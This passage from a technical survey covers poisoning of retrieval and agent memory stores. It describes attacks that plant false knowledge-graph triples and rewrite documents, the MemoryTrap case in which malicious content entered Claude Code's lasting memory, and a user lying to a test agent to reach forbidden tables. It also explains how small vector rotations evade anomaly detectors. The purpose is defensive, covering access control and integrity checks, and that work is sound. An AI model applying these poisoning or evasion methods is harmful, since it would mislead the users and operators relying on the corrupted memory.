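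*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called GragPoison that exploits this property. In the paper's example, detecting and blocking the malicious program Stuxnet both depend on which technique it uses, so one false statement about the technique makes both answers wrong. Given a list of target questions, the attack picks the relation that the most questions share, then the relation that covers the most remaining questions, until all are covered. When GPT-4o wrote the false text, each poisoned relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average. The shared relation can lie in the middle of a path as well as at the end. On 130 questions that needed three steps, the attack produced wrong answers 87.8% of the time.

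### False triples that complete a chain

GragPoison works through documents, but in the experiments closest to direct access, researchers insert false triples into the graph itself. In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who can read the graph and add to it, but cannot change or delete existing triples. The attacker doesn't know the correct answers or how the system searches the graph.

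For each question, GPT-4 proposed five plausible wrong answers, which the researchers matched to entities already in the graph. A model trained on such graphs then proposed sequences of relations that could lead from the question's subject to an answer. The attack follows genuine triples as far as the last step and adds a false one there:

$$s\xrightarrow{\text{true}}x_1\xrightarrow{\text{true}}\cdots\xrightarrow{\text{true}}x_n\xrightarrow{\text{false}}w$$

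Here *s* is the subject of the question, each *x* is an intermediate entity on the path, and *w* is the wrong answer. When the graph contains too few suitable paths, the attacker also fabricates the earlier links, using a randomly chosen entity as a bridge.

One question was which language people speak in the place that appointed the politician Michelle Bachelet to office. The correct path in the graph ran from Bachelet to Chile to Spanish. The attack added false triples linking Chile to other languages, including Italian, and the system then answered Italian, German, French and Spanish. The model also received false triples for Dutch and Portuguese but left those languages out of its answer.

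Zhao and colleagues used two sets of questions about Freebase, a large public graph of general knowledge. WebQSP has 1,628 questions that need one or two steps, and CWQ has 3,531, about a fifth of which need three or more. For each question, the attack added at most 20 triples to the part of the graph around the question's subject, which held about 4,200 triples on average. Of the four retrieval methods, RoG and GCR retrieve chains of triples, while G-retriever and SubgraphRAG retrieve a subgraph. All figures in the table are percentages, and F1 measures how well the list of answers overlaps with the correct list.

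| Method and questions | F1 before → after | Exactly correct before → after | First answer was the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 70.3 → 38.1 | 45.8 → 8.9 | 42.8 |
| RoG, CWQ | 54.9 → 36.5 | 47.2 → 26.7 | 43.2 |
| GCR, WebQSP | 71.1 → 63.9 | 44.3 → 34.5 | 14.4 |
| GCR, CWQ | 52.3 → 46.9 | 36.8 → 31.4 | 19.1 |
| SubgraphRAG, WebQSP | 66.9 → 50.2 | 51.3 → 27.5 | 18.9 |
| SubgraphRAG, CWQ | 49.7 → 41.8 | 41.6 → 32.9 | 29.0 |
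| G-retriever, WebQSP | 52.4 → 46.3 | 31.9 → 25.9 | 15.0 |

Adding 20 random triples per question lowered RoG's F1 on WebQSP only to 67.4, so the completed chains caused most of the damage. Zhao and colleagues infer from the fall in RoG's exactly correct answers that the attack corrupted about 81% of the questions RoG had answered correctly. This overstates the harm, because a single extra wrong answer makes an exact match fail. RoG still gave at least one correct answer to 75.6% of the WebQSP questions, down from 85.9% before the attack.

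In more detailed tests of RoG and SubgraphRAG, at least one false triple reached the model for more than 90% of the questions, but the models often did not use it in their answers. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG's output included a false answer for only about half of the questions where a false triple reached the model.

GCR held up better than RoG, probably more because of how it selects its chains than because a general-purpose model makes its final choice. Zhao and colleagues suggest the model is the reason, but when they gave the same model, GPT-3.5-turbo, the chains that RoG had retrieved, F1 fell by 36%, compared with 10% for GCR.

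The study left changing or deleting existing triples to future work. The systems still often gave correct answers, which an attacker would remove by redirecting the genuine triples, so these results may understate what full write access allows.

### Attacks that let the system build the graph

Many systems build their graph from documents. A language model extracts entities and relations from each passage, and the software combines mentions of the same entity. In Microsoft's GraphRAG, the model also summarizes groups of closely connected entities, called communities. LightRAG is a simpler system of the same type. An attacker who has access only to the documents has to write text that survives this process.

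GragPoison adds passages that present a false relation as a recent change replacing the true one. Other passages connect the false entity to several other entities, which makes it look established. Liang and colleagues tested the attack on GraphRAG with four sets of about 300 questions. When they aimed for a specific wrong answer, they got it for 74% to 95% of questions. Going from no extra connections to three raised the success rate by 40% to 60%.

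Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, changed existing text instead of adding to it. Their targeted attack, TKPA, finds the passages that matter most for one question and has a language model rewrite them. It produced the intended wrong answer for 93.1% of questions about *The Little Prince* and 91.3% on average over three texts. The paper pairs the 93.1% with an edit of 48 words out of 94,496, but that was the smallest edit to *The Little Prince*, and the average was 155 words.

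Their other attack, UKPA, aims to damage answers in general. It changes pronouns and names so that the system no longer links passages about the same entity. This is the reverse of the merger in the supplier graph. If half the documents about Marlow Pumps were filed under a separate entity called "the valve firm", the path from the valve might stop before it reached an account. In a Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War, changing 60 of 134,072 words, less than 0.05%, cut GraphRAG's accuracy from 95% to 50% and LightRAG's from 90% to 45%.

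The original GraphRAG graph had 379 relations and the rebuilt one had 390, but only 28% of the original relations remained. Some of that change may be ordinary variation in what the language model extracts. Wen and colleagues do not report a comparison with a graph rebuilt from unedited text, which would measure that variation. They also used only 20 to 30 questions per document, so the accuracy figures are approximate.

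*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that invents a history starting with a true fact and ending with the false one. In the supplier example, a text might say that Marlow Pumps used account 11 until a reorganization and then moved to account 22. The new claim then appears to update the old one rather than contradict it. When it targets several questions, the attack also invents relations between the false stories so that they support each other.

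### Whether graphs resist poisoning

Some researchers expect a knowledge graph to be harder to poison than a collection of texts, and ordinary text attacks do succeed less often against graphs. Liang and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG, an attack that adds passages stating a wrong answer to a particular question. Depending on the questions, it succeeded in 70% to 97% of cases against plain vector retrieval and in 58% to 68% against GraphRAG.

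Chen and colleagues found a larger gap. The table shows the share of questions for which the system gave the attacker's answer, averaged over three question sets. Global search chooses communities by their summaries, and local search chooses individual entities and relations. HippoRAG 2, a graph system modelled on human memory, does not distinguish between global and local search.

| System | PoisonedRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
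|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector retrieval | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

GragPoison did much worse here than in its developers' tests. On MuSiQue, a benchmark both studies used, it still reached 80.2% with local search, so most of the difference comes from questions outside MuSiQue and from global search.

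Liang and colleagues give two reasons for the resistance. First, the language model that builds the graph may leave out the false statement, or keep the accurate version when it processes both together. Second, GraphRAG ranks relations higher when their entities have many other relations, and a newly invented entity has few.

An attacker who edits triples directly skips graph construction. Ranking still works against a newly added false entity, but the attacker can give that entity more relations or redirect a genuine relation to an entity that is already well connected. Much of the resistance therefore wouldn't apply to an attacker with write access.

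*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) says researchers agree that the graph gives attackers another target rather than adding a defence. It also notes that the studies' percentages are hard to compare because each study used its own systems and definition of success.

### What the text attacks imply for direct edits

The text attacks show that once a false relation is in the graph, systems often retrieve it and models often rely on it. An attacker who edits triples can add any false relation with certainty and can also remove the true one, so the text attacks' success rates don't apply directly to that attacker and are probably too low.

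Two features of systems such as GraphRAG can limit the effect of a direct edit. First, GraphRAG gives the model original passages and community summaries as well as relations. If the attacker changes only the triple about Marlow Pumps, the invoice passage may still name account 11, and the model will be given conflicting information. Second, these systems keep the documents. Liang and colleagues note that GraphRAG has to rebuild its index when the documents change. A rebuild from clean documents would erase a direct edit, whereas false text in the documents would survive a rebuild. If an agent writes what it learns straight into the graph, there may be no documents to rebuild from, and a direct edit could last much longer.

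### False triples that the owner plants

A graph's owner may also add false triples on purpose. *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes AURA, a system that fills a valuable graph with plausible falsehoods so that a stolen copy gives wrong answers.

AURA begins by looking for the smallest set of entities that touches every relation. If *V* is the set of entities and *E* the set of relations between them, it wants

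$$C^*=\arg\min_{C\subseteq V}|C|\quad\text{such that } u\in C \text{ or } v\in C \text{ for every } (u,v)\in E$$

Finding the exact minimum number of entities takes too long on a large graph, so AURA approximates it. On a graph with 1.76 million entities, fewer than 20,000 (about 1%) were enough. For each of these entities, one model proposes false relations and another invents a similar but fake entity. AURA gives the fake entity all the relations of the real one so that searches return both. AURA then keeps the candidate that changes a test system's answers most. Every item in the graph also carries an encrypted flag that marks it as real or planted. The owner's software decrypts the flags of the items it retrieves and discards the planted ones before passing the rest to the language model.

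Wang and colleagues tested a simulated thief's system with four language models and four sets of questions. With the altered graph, the system failed on 94% to 96% of the questions it had answered correctly with the clean graph. The owner's system gave the same answers as before and took at most about 14% longer.

These failure rates are far higher than those Zhao and colleagues reported, although both studies used WebQSP. AURA counts an answer as a failure if it mixes true and false facts or if the system declines to answer. It also chose its false triples for their effect on answers, and the test system gave the model everything relevant instead of a short selection.

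AURA differs from corruption in that the owner approved the changes and can reverse their effect. The planted triples look no different from an attacker's. If the company connects a new agent to the graph and forgets the filter, the triples will mislead that agent just as they would the thief's.

The filter also doesn't protect the owner against corruption, because the flag records only whether an item is planted and doesn't depend on what the triple states. If an attacker changes the account in a genuine triple, the flag still marks it as genuine. The attacker could also copy the flag of a known true triple onto a new false one.

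AURA depends on the key staying secret. If it leaks, a thief can remove the planted triples and make the stolen graph useful again. Changing the key protects only copies made later. Someone who has both the key and write access can also mark true triples as planted, so that the owner's software discards them. Those facts would then be missing from the agent's answers even though they were still in the store.

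### Checks designed for graphs

A schema is a set of rules about what a graph may contain, such as which kinds of entities a relation can join and how many relations of one kind an entity may have. Three checks on the supplier graph would perform as follows:

| Check | Supplier added | Account deleted | Account redirected | Suppliers merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Uses" must join a supplier to an account | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
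| Each supplier must use exactly one account | Misses | Catches | Misses | Catches |
| Each stored triple must match its source document | Catches | Misses | Catches | Catches |

Whether counting rules help depends on the subject. They would not have helped with Chile, because a country can have several languages, or with a deleted payment hold, because most suppliers have none. Zhao and colleagues inserted triples that used only relations and entities already in the graph, and they asked for answers of a plausible kind, so many of the triples would probably satisfy a rule about types. None of these experiments tested schema rules, so the rules' value against real attacks is uncertain. An attacker with full control of the database could also switch the rules off, so permissions on particular relations matter too.

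A contradiction check looks for facts that cannot both be true. It would catch a second account for Marlow Pumps but not a redirected one, because the true account is no longer in the graph. GragPoison and KEPo avoid contradictions by presenting false facts as updates. Liang and colleagues tried generating three answers to each question and looking for inconsistent reasoning. This stopped roughly 10% of otherwise successful attacks on the geographical and medical questions and was ineffective on the cybersecurity ones. Letting the model use its own general knowledge lowered the attacks' success rate by 0.9 to 5.8 percentage points. It would probably help even less with a company's private suppliers, which are not in the model's training data.

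AURA provides the best available evidence on statistical checks, because Wang and colleagues tried to find the planted triples without the key. They had added 252,145 to the graph of one benchmark. A detector that looks for unusual connections found 4.1% of them, and one that looks for unlikely combinations of entities found 3.3%. Together they found 5.5%. A stronger method represents entities and relations as vectors and scores each triple by

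$$-\lVert \mathbf{h}+\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{t}\rVert$$

where **h**, **r** and **t** stand for the subject, the relation and the object. In a plausible triple, **h** + **r** lies close to **t**, so the score is near zero. Removing the triples with the lowest scores eliminated 19.8% of the planted ones, even though the researchers had trained the method on the clean graph, which a thief would not have. AURA selects its falsehoods for plausibility, so these methods might catch more of a careless attacker's triples.

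A link from each triple to its source document is more promising. The checker can open the document and see whether it names account 11 or account 22. To detect deletions, it also has to look in the graph for every fact in the documents.

Liang and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by labelling each passage with a trust score for its source, 5 out of 5 for clean sources and 3 out of 5 for questionable ones. GragPoison's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 89.2% to 45.7%, a much larger drop than with the other defences they tried. The attack still worked almost half the time, even with every label correct. An attacker who can edit triples could probably edit their labels and source links as well. The check therefore needs documents and source records that the attacker cannot change, or signatures that reveal any changes.

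## Access control: who may read and write which memories

Most of the checks described so far fail if the attacker can also edit the evidence they rely on. Access control (the rules a system enforces on who may read or write which data) is meant to prevent unauthorized edits. For the shop's customer-service agent, it determines which people and programs can change the refund rule.

### Four controls that stop different attackers

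An operator can restrict access in four ways, and a system can be strict about one and careless about the others.

| Control | What the system checks | Corruption it blocks | Corruption it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Whether a machine can connect to the database at all | Writes by strangers on the internet, even if the login has a flaw | Writes from machines inside the network, including the agent's own server |
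| Authentication | Who is making the request | Anonymous writes | Writes by someone with a stolen key |
| Authorization | Whether that identity may perform this operation | Writes with a key that only permits reading | Harmful writes of a permitted kind |
| Tenant separation | Whose records the request affects | One customer's changes to another customer's records | False entries in the customer's own records |

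The missing control has differed from one real exposure to the next. The open ChromaDB databases that UpGuard found had no authentication, Moltbook had no authorization rules, and ChromaDB's Python server does not separate tenants.

### Permissions for a customer-service agent

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs. Suppose the shop's agent uses two kinds of memory. One holds rules that an ingestion service copies from the shop's documents, and the other holds notes about individual customers that a memory writer adds after each conversation.

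| Identity | Read | Insert | Change | Delete | Alter schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion service | Rules | Rules | Rules | Rules | No |
| Agent reader | Rules, and notes on the current customer | No | No | No | No |
| Memory writer | No | Notes on the current customer | No | No | No |
| Administrator | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The memory writer can't edit old notes. If a customer switches from German to English, the memory writer adds a new note, and the agent uses the later one. When a customer asks the shop to erase their data, an employee starts a separate job that deletes it.

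The ingestion service's credential is the most dangerous to lose of those that programs use every day. A thief could raise the refund limit from €500 to €5,000, move the test note's vector next to the refund question's, or delete the approval rule. Any of these changes would affect every customer, though the thief couldn't access the notes about individual customers. The service doesn't take requests from the public, so the shop can keep it on a closed part of the network.

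A thief with the agent reader's credential can read the rules and one customer's notes but can't change anything. That breaches confidentiality. The thief could also use the data to plan an attack but would need another credential to carry it out.

A thief who has the memory writer's credential can add false notes about the current customer, such as one saying that a manager has already approved a €900 refund. The genuine notes stay in place and can still influence the agent, and their presence helped a great deal in the small test by Sunil and colleagues. But an agent that always trusts the latest note will still act on the false one. The shop should apply that rule only to minor facts, such as the preferred language, and have the agent look up approvals in the refund system.

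A thief with an administrator's credential can get almost full access. The table gives administrators no access to the records, but someone who can alter the schema can usually change permissions too, including their own. The shop should issue this credential to named people and keep it off the machines that run the agent and the ingestion service.

### Row-level security in PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL, a widely used relational database, can serve as a vector database with the pgvector extension, which lets it store vectors and search them by similarity. The vectors sit in ordinary table rows, so PostgreSQL's row-level security applies to them. According to *Row Security Policies* in the PostgreSQL 18 documentation, row-level security is off by default, and anyone with permission to use a table can reach all its rows. Once the table's owner turns it on, the database refuses access to every row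 unless a rule allows it.

For the table of customer notes, the shop's rules could look like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE notes ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY read_own ON notes FOR SELECT TO agent_reader
  USING (customer = current_setting('shop.customer'));

CREATE POLICY add_own ON notes FOR INSERT TO memory_writer
  WITH CHECK (customer = current_setting('shop.customer')
              AND source = 'conversation');
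```

Here `shop.customer` is a setting in which the shop's software records the logged-in customer's number.

The `USING` condition in the first rule limits which existing rows the agent reader can see. PostgreSQL tests it before any conditions in the query itself, so the agent's search returns only the current customer's notes. The `WITH CHECK` condition in the second rule limits what a new row may contain. This test applies to the row's proposed contents, not its previous contents, according to *CREATE POLICY* from Apache Cloudberry, a database derived from PostgreSQL.

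Both conditions are needed to prevent corruption. If the second rule accepted any row, an attacker could store a false note under another customer's number, and the first rule would then let that customer's agent read it. The condition on `source` also stops the memory writer from passing off a note as an official rule.

PostgreSQL can also limit permissions by column. A program that marks complaints as resolved could have permission to update the status column but not the text or vector columns.

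PostgreSQL raises an error when a new row fails its check, but when a user tries to change a row they cannot see, it only reports that it changed zero rows. An attempt to overwrite other customers' notes may therefore leave no error message for the operator to notice.

Some users and operations are exempt from the rules:

- Superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute ignore all of them.
- The table's owner normally ignores them too, unless the owner chooses to be subject to them. The owner can also turn them off.
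- Commands that act on a whole table, such as `TRUNCATE`, which empties it, do not consult them.
- Checks on unique keys and on references between tables bypass them, which can reveal that a hidden row exists.

The exemption for owners is easy to overlook. An application that connects with the account that created its tables is normally treated as their owner, so the rules don't restrict it.

By default, PostgreSQL allows access if any one rule allows it, so a broad rule left over from testing overrides all the narrow ones. An operator can instead mark a rule as restrictive, so that every request must satisfy it. In an example in PostgreSQL's documentation, such a rule prevents an administrator who connects over the network from seeing any rows. A rule that looks up a user's rights in a second table may also use the old rights if someone is changing them at the same moment.

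Memory software often writes with a single command that inserts a record or updates it if it already exists. Rasheed (2025), in *pgsql*, announced a correction to PostgreSQL's documentation, which had left out some of the rules that apply to this command. Operators who relied on the older page should test the command again.

Even correct access rules may not stop one customer from disrupting another's searches. An approximate index typically finds a limited number of close vectors first, and the database then drops those the user may not see. An attacker with an ordinary account could fill their own notes with vectors close to common refund questions. The index might then find mostly the attacker's vectors, and once the database dropped them, other customers' agents would get few results or none. This is an inference from how these indexes work. A separate index for each customer would prevent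 the disruption. Newer versions of pgvector can also keep searching until they have enough visible rows, up to a limit.

### Why a filter in the query is not access control

Vector databases usually accept a filter with each search, such as "only records for customer 4711". The results can look the same as with row-level security, but the caller sets the filter. If the customer's browser supplies the number, the customer can change it. If the language model writes the filter, someone may be able to change it with a crafted prompt.

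In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park describes an attack on Pandora, a test agent that turns questions into database queries. Pandora's prompts prohibited access to certain tables, but a user got the model to query them by lying about whose data they held and giving invented examples. The database ran the query because its own permissions didn't forbid it. Park's test involved reading data, but a model that fills in the customer number when it saves a note could make the same kind of mistake and save a false note to another customer's memory.

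A search filter also doesn't restrict who can write the value it checks. An attacker who can insert records can label a false note with customer number 4711, and the note will pass the filter whenever that customer's agent searches.

It is safer for server code to take the customer number from the login session and add the filter itself, where neither the user nor the model can alter it. This is a reasonable design for a database without row-level rules. But the database still accepts any customer number the code sends, so one forgotten filter or a stolen key exposes every customer's records.

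The PostgreSQL rules above have a related weakness. They rely on the setting that holds the customer's number, and an agent that can run SQL it writes can change that setting. The shop should let the model choose only the search text and keep the rest of the query fixed.

### What six databases offer

An operator can enforce only the parts of the shop's design that the database supports. Qdrant's *Security & Access Control* and Pinecone's *Security overview* describe what those two products support. Milvus's *Authenticate User Access* explains the login, and Zilliz's *Cluster Resource Privileges & Privilege Groups* lists the permissions in Zilliz Cloud, a managed version of Milvus.

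| Product | Default | Finest write permission | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milvus | Login off until the operator enables it | Insert, delete, upsert and import separately, per collection (Zilliz Cloud) | September 2025 for the login; permissions page undated |
| Qdrant | Self-hosted: no login, open on all network interfaces. Cloud: key required | All record changes together, per collection | Undated; covers version 1.20 |
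| Weaviate | New cloud clusters since version 1.30: role-based control on | Create, update and delete separately, per collection and tenant | June 2025 to April 2026 |
| Pinecone | Key required | All record changes together, per project | June 2026 |
| Chroma | No login | By role, but the Python server does not confine a role to its tenant | June 2026 |
| Neo4j | Login required | Create, delete and set properties separately, per node label or relation type (Enterprise Edition) | Version 5 |

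Milvus creates a root user with a published initial password, so requiring a login adds little protection until the operator changes that password. Weaviate allows anonymous access but warns against using it outside local development.

The memory writer in the shop's design may insert notes but not change or delete them. Qdrant can't limit a key in this way. According to its access table from June 2026, a key that can insert records in a collection can also overwrite their texts, change their vectors and delete them. The same key can delete the collection's snapshots, the copies an operator would use to restore it, though it can't load a snapshot of its own. An operator should therefore keep additional copies somewhere this key gives no access.

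Zilliz Cloud does separate inserting from deleting, but its ready-made permission groups combine reading with all kinds of writing. Operators who want a different combination must ask Zilliz to enable a feature that is still in private preview. In Weaviate, a permission consists of an action, a resource and optional limits. Weaviate's client code shows that a permission for records can name both a collection and a tenant. If each customer is a separate tenant, Weaviate therefore comes closest to the shop's design of the vector databases in the table.

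Pinecone separates access to records from permission to create or delete indexes. An operator can give the agent reader a key that allows only searching and the ingestion service a key that also allows writing. But a key's permissions apply to a whole project, so setting different permissions for the rules and the customer notes requires two projects.

Permissions by relation type suit graph databases such as Neo4j well. In the supplier graph, the purchasing department's import job could be allowed to write "comes from" relations, while only a finance program could write the "uses" relations that lead to bank accounts. A thief with the import job's key could still connect the V7 valve to the wrong supplier, but couldn't change the bank account linked to Marlow Pumps. Neo4j's free Community Edition lacks these permissions.

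Qdrant's access tokens can expire and can be limited to certain collections, but a token that omits the access field gets full management rights. The server's admin key signs every token, so anyone who has that key can create new ones offline. An operator can also tie a token to a stored record and revoke the token by changing that record, for example by changing a user's role. However, an attacker who can edit the record could make a revoked token valid again.

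The servers in a Qdrant cluster also exchange data through an internal port. Until version 1.20, they did not check for a key on that port by default, so operators had to rely on network restrictions to block outsiders.

### The agent's own permissions

An agent has permissions, like an employee, but it may also follow instructions from anyone whose text it reads. If it uses one service credential for all its users, any user's request could reach every user's memory, because the credential authorizes the agent without identifying the user behind each request.

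The attack by Dong and colleagues on a medical agent depended on a shared memory, so separate memories would have stopped it. However, separate memories also prevent the agent from learning from one customer's case how to handle another's. The shop could still share such lessons by having an employee review them and add them to the rules.

An agent's access also depends on which tools it can call. *Qdrant MCP* is a connecting program that gives an agent one tool for each operation in Qdrant, including editing vectors and managing snapshots. An attacker could use a malicious web page to try to get the agent to edit a vector, which normal inputs usually don't allow. The program has a read-only mode, which is the right choice for an agent that only needs to search.

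Credentials that belong to one user and expire quickly reduce these risks, especially in combination with a separate service for writing:

1. When a customer logs in, the shop's login system issues a token that names the customer and expires after, say, fifteen minutes.
2. The agent's software attaches the token to each memory request. The model never sees the token, so nobody can talk it into changing or revealing it.
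3. For a search, the database (or a small program in front of it) takes the customer's number from the token and returns only that customer's notes and the shop's rules.
4. To save a note, the agent sends plain text to the write service. The service takes the customer's number from the token, computes the vector, marks the note as coming from a conversation and stores it.

Under these controls, someone who takes over a conversation can add false notes about only one customer, and each note's vector must be computed from its text. They can't move a vector, change a rule or delete a warning. A stolen token soon stops working, but any notes the thief has added remain.

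The write service becomes a valuable target because it can add notes about any customer. Row-level rules in the database don't help much if the database relies on the service to identify the logged-in customer, so the database would have to verify the token independently. Still, the service is easier to secure than the agent because it is a much smaller program and doesn't follow instructions in the text it stores.

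### What OWASP and FINOS recommend

OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used security guidance, covers this subject in two of its lists of major risks. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the list for applications built on language models, makes four recommendations:

- Use fine-grained permissions and strictly partition data between groups of users.
- Accept data only from trusted, verified sources, and regularly check the stored knowledge for poisoning.
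- Review data from different sources before combining them, and classify them so that permissions can depend on the classification.
- Keep detailed logs of retrieval that nobody can alter.

The first recommendation supports the shop's design, but the entry mainly covers reading. It recommends permissions because one group might see another's data, and it recommends logging retrieval but doesn't mention writes. Its example of poisoning is a job application with hidden instructions, which enters through the normal input. An operator worried about direct corruption should restrict write access just as strictly and log every change.

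SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 list still includes vector and embedding weaknesses. According to the security vendor Invicti, the entry has moved from eighth to ninth and its scope is unchanged.

The other list covers AI agents, and its entry ASI06 deals with memory and context poisoning. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of that entry, argues that memory deserves the same scrutiny as credentials and execution paths. Effective defences, according to *OWASP ASI06* by the vendor PointGuard AI, include checking content before the agent saves it, separating memory by user and tenant, scoring entries by their origin, letting unverified entries lose weight over time, and having a person review risky uses of memory. Only the separation is access control in the strict sense, since the other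 defences deal with entries from writers who already have permission.

*OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes OWASP's reference software for this entry, which sits between an agent and its memory and applies a policy to every read and write the agent makes. Like other filters of this kind, it can respond to a write made directly to the memory store only when the agent later reads the altered memory.

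FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has a draft entry in its threat catalogue titled *Embedding-store poisoning degrades retrieved context*. It describes an attacker with write access who puts misleading embeddings into a vector store. The entry lists three controls: assessing and classifying data, encrypting stored data, and applying the source documents' access rules at retrieval.

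Encryption, retrieval controls and quality checks are an odd match for this threat, since none of them restricts who may write to memory. Encryption stops someone who copies the disk from reading it, but an attacker with a valid key writes through the database, which encrypts the false entry like any other. Retrieval controls keep users from seeing documents they aren't authorized to see. A quality check could catch some false entries, but only if the operator repeats it on the stored data.

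Neither OWASP's vector entry nor FINOS's threat entry gives a measured effect for any of its controls. The experiments in earlier sections don't either, because each fixes the attacker's level of access and measures what the attacker can do with it. Invicti reports that OWASP checked its 2026 list against 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Those counts could show how common a problem is, but not how much a particular permission would have helped.

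It is unclear how often operators set access rules correctly and how often the software enforces them. A laboratory test of a single rule would not be very informative, because a read-only key either permits a write or doesn't. Measuring these rates would take a survey of working systems that tests writing as well as reading. UpGuard's scan of ChromaDB databases did not test writing.

### What permissions cannot prevent

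A flaw in the database, such as Milvus's open management port or ChromaToast, can let an attacker bypass its permissions. Network isolation still helps, unless the attacker is already inside the network.

Administrators remain a risk even if the software has no flaws, because someone must be able to repair the database and assign permissions. Operators can limit this power. Weaviate can restrict people who manage roles to granting permissions at their own level, so they can't promote themselves. An operator can also require two people to approve changes to memories such as refund rules. But a PostgreSQL superuser can ignore every row-level rule, and a hosting provider's staff may have similar power. Detecting changes made by these people requires evidence they cannot alter.

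Permissions also fail when an attacker deceives someone who is allowed to write. The post on OWASP's site describes a case that researchers at Cisco called MemoryTrap. A developer copied a software project and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for help with it. The agent suggested installing some missing packages, and the developer agreed. Malicious content then reached the agent's lasting memory and global configuration, where it continued to influence the agent in other projects and after restarts.

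Programs that a developer installs usually run with the developer's permissions, so an ordinary access rule would probably have allowed these writes. A stricter rule that let only the agent's memory software write to its memory might have blocked them if the installed package wrote there directly, but it would not have helped if the package had prompted the agent to save the content.

Anthropic's fix reduced the authority of user memories and did not depend on who could write them. Since version 2.1.50, Claude Code no longer puts these memories in its system prompt, the part of the input that the model gives the most weight. According to OWASP, this narrowed the specific attack route that Cisco had found. A false memory can still be stored, but the model no longer receives it as part of the system prompt.

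## Proving that stored entries are unchanged and complete

Permissions cannot stop a database administrator or a thief with a valid key from changing the refund rule. But an operator can use hashes and signatures to ensure that such a change leaves evidence the person who made it cannot erase. A cryptographic hash function turns any data into a short value of fixed length, and in practice nobody can find other data that give the same value. A digital signature is a value computed from data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can use it to detect a change in the data.

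A check can support four different claims about a store, and the shop's refund rule could violate each of them.

| Claim | How the refund rule could violate it |
|---|---|
| The entry is unchanged | Someone has edited "€500" to "€5,000" |
| The entry came from this writer | A stranger has added a rule in the ingestion service's style |
| The store is complete and current | The rule is missing, or last year's limit is back |
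| The search ran correctly | The store holds the rule, but the server leaves it out of the results |

A rule can satisfy all four claims and still be false. If someone falsifies the refund policy before the ingestion service imports it, the service signs the false text with its own key. The store then holds the latest version of every entry, and the search correctly returns the rule. Every check succeeds, and the agent approves the €900 refund.

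### Recomputing the vector from the text

In the simplest check, the operator embeds each stored text again and compares the result with the stored vector. This needs no keys and works on an existing store. In the refund example, the test note's text gives (0, 1), but the attacker has stored (0.8, 0.6). The cosine between the two is 0.6, so the mismatch is obvious.

The comparison needs some tolerance, because different hardware or software can produce slightly different numbers for the same text. That tolerance also lets an attacker turn a vector unnoticed, by up to about 8 degrees if the check accepts any cosine above 0.99, or about 2.6 degrees if the limit is 0.999. The test note's vector had to turn by about 37 degrees to rank above the approval rule, so either limit would have exposed the change. In real stores, several records can be at nearly the same distance from a question, and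 a much smaller turn may change their order.

Compression can make a strict limit impossible. In tests reported in *VectorSmuggle*, storing each number in a single byte left the cosine unchanged to three decimal places. Product quantization, which replaces blocks of numbers with the nearest entries from a small table, reduced the cosine between untouched vectors and their originals to 0.76 at one compression level and 0.88 at another. A limit loose enough to accept 0.76 would also accept a turn of 40 degrees, which was enough for the test note. These tests used random vectors with 128 dimensions, and real embeddings may survive compression better. An operator who uses product quantization should keep the uncompressed vectors for checking.

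The operator also needs the exact model that produced the vectors, since even two versions of one model can be incompatible, as Li and colleagues found with GTE. The operator must prepare the text the same way, including any step such as adding a document's title before embedding. If a provider withdraws a hosted model, the check stops working until the operator embeds the whole store again.

Each check requires running the embedding model once. At the speed Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured on a Raspberry Pi 5, this takes nearly two seconds per passage. An ordinary server is much faster, but checking many millions of records still takes a lot of computing.

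Checking a random sample of records takes less work than checking all of them, but it reliably detects only large attacks. If 1% of the records carry planted vectors, as in the standard test of the Black-Hole Attack, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If an attacker changed a single record among a million, a sample of that size would almost certainly not include it.

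The operator could instead recompute only the records that each search returns. This would expose the test note as soon as it displaced the approval rule, but it would miss an approval rule that an attacker had moved away from refund questions, because that rule would no longer appear in the results.

Recomputing an entry's embedding from its stored text doesn't reveal tampering if the attacker has changed the text and the vector to match. For example, an attacker can change "€500" to "€5,000" and then store the embedding of the new sentence. The check also doesn't detect deleted records or altered metadata.

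### Why small rotations escape statistical detectors

An approach that takes less work is to look at the vectors alone and flag any that seem unusual. *VectorSmuggle* tests this, though the paper is about data theft. In its main scenario, an insider who can write to the ingestion process and read backups hides confidential data in small changes to the vectors. An accomplice who has the original vectors later decodes the data from the differences.

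The main test used 68 text passages embedded with a 3,072-dimensional OpenAI model. Two standard anomaly detectors were trained on 27 of the clean vectors, then tested on distinguishing the other 41 from altered copies. The table gives the better detector's AUC, the probability that it rates an altered vector as more unusual than a clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Change to the vectors | Cosine with the original | Best AUC |
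|---|---|---|
| Light random noise | 0.964 | 0.80 |
| Twice as much noise | 0.874 | 1.00 |
| The same offset added to every vector | 0.527 | 1.00 |
| Small rotations | 1.000 | 0.50 |

A rotation takes two of a vector's coordinates, *x* and *y*, and turns them by an angle θ:

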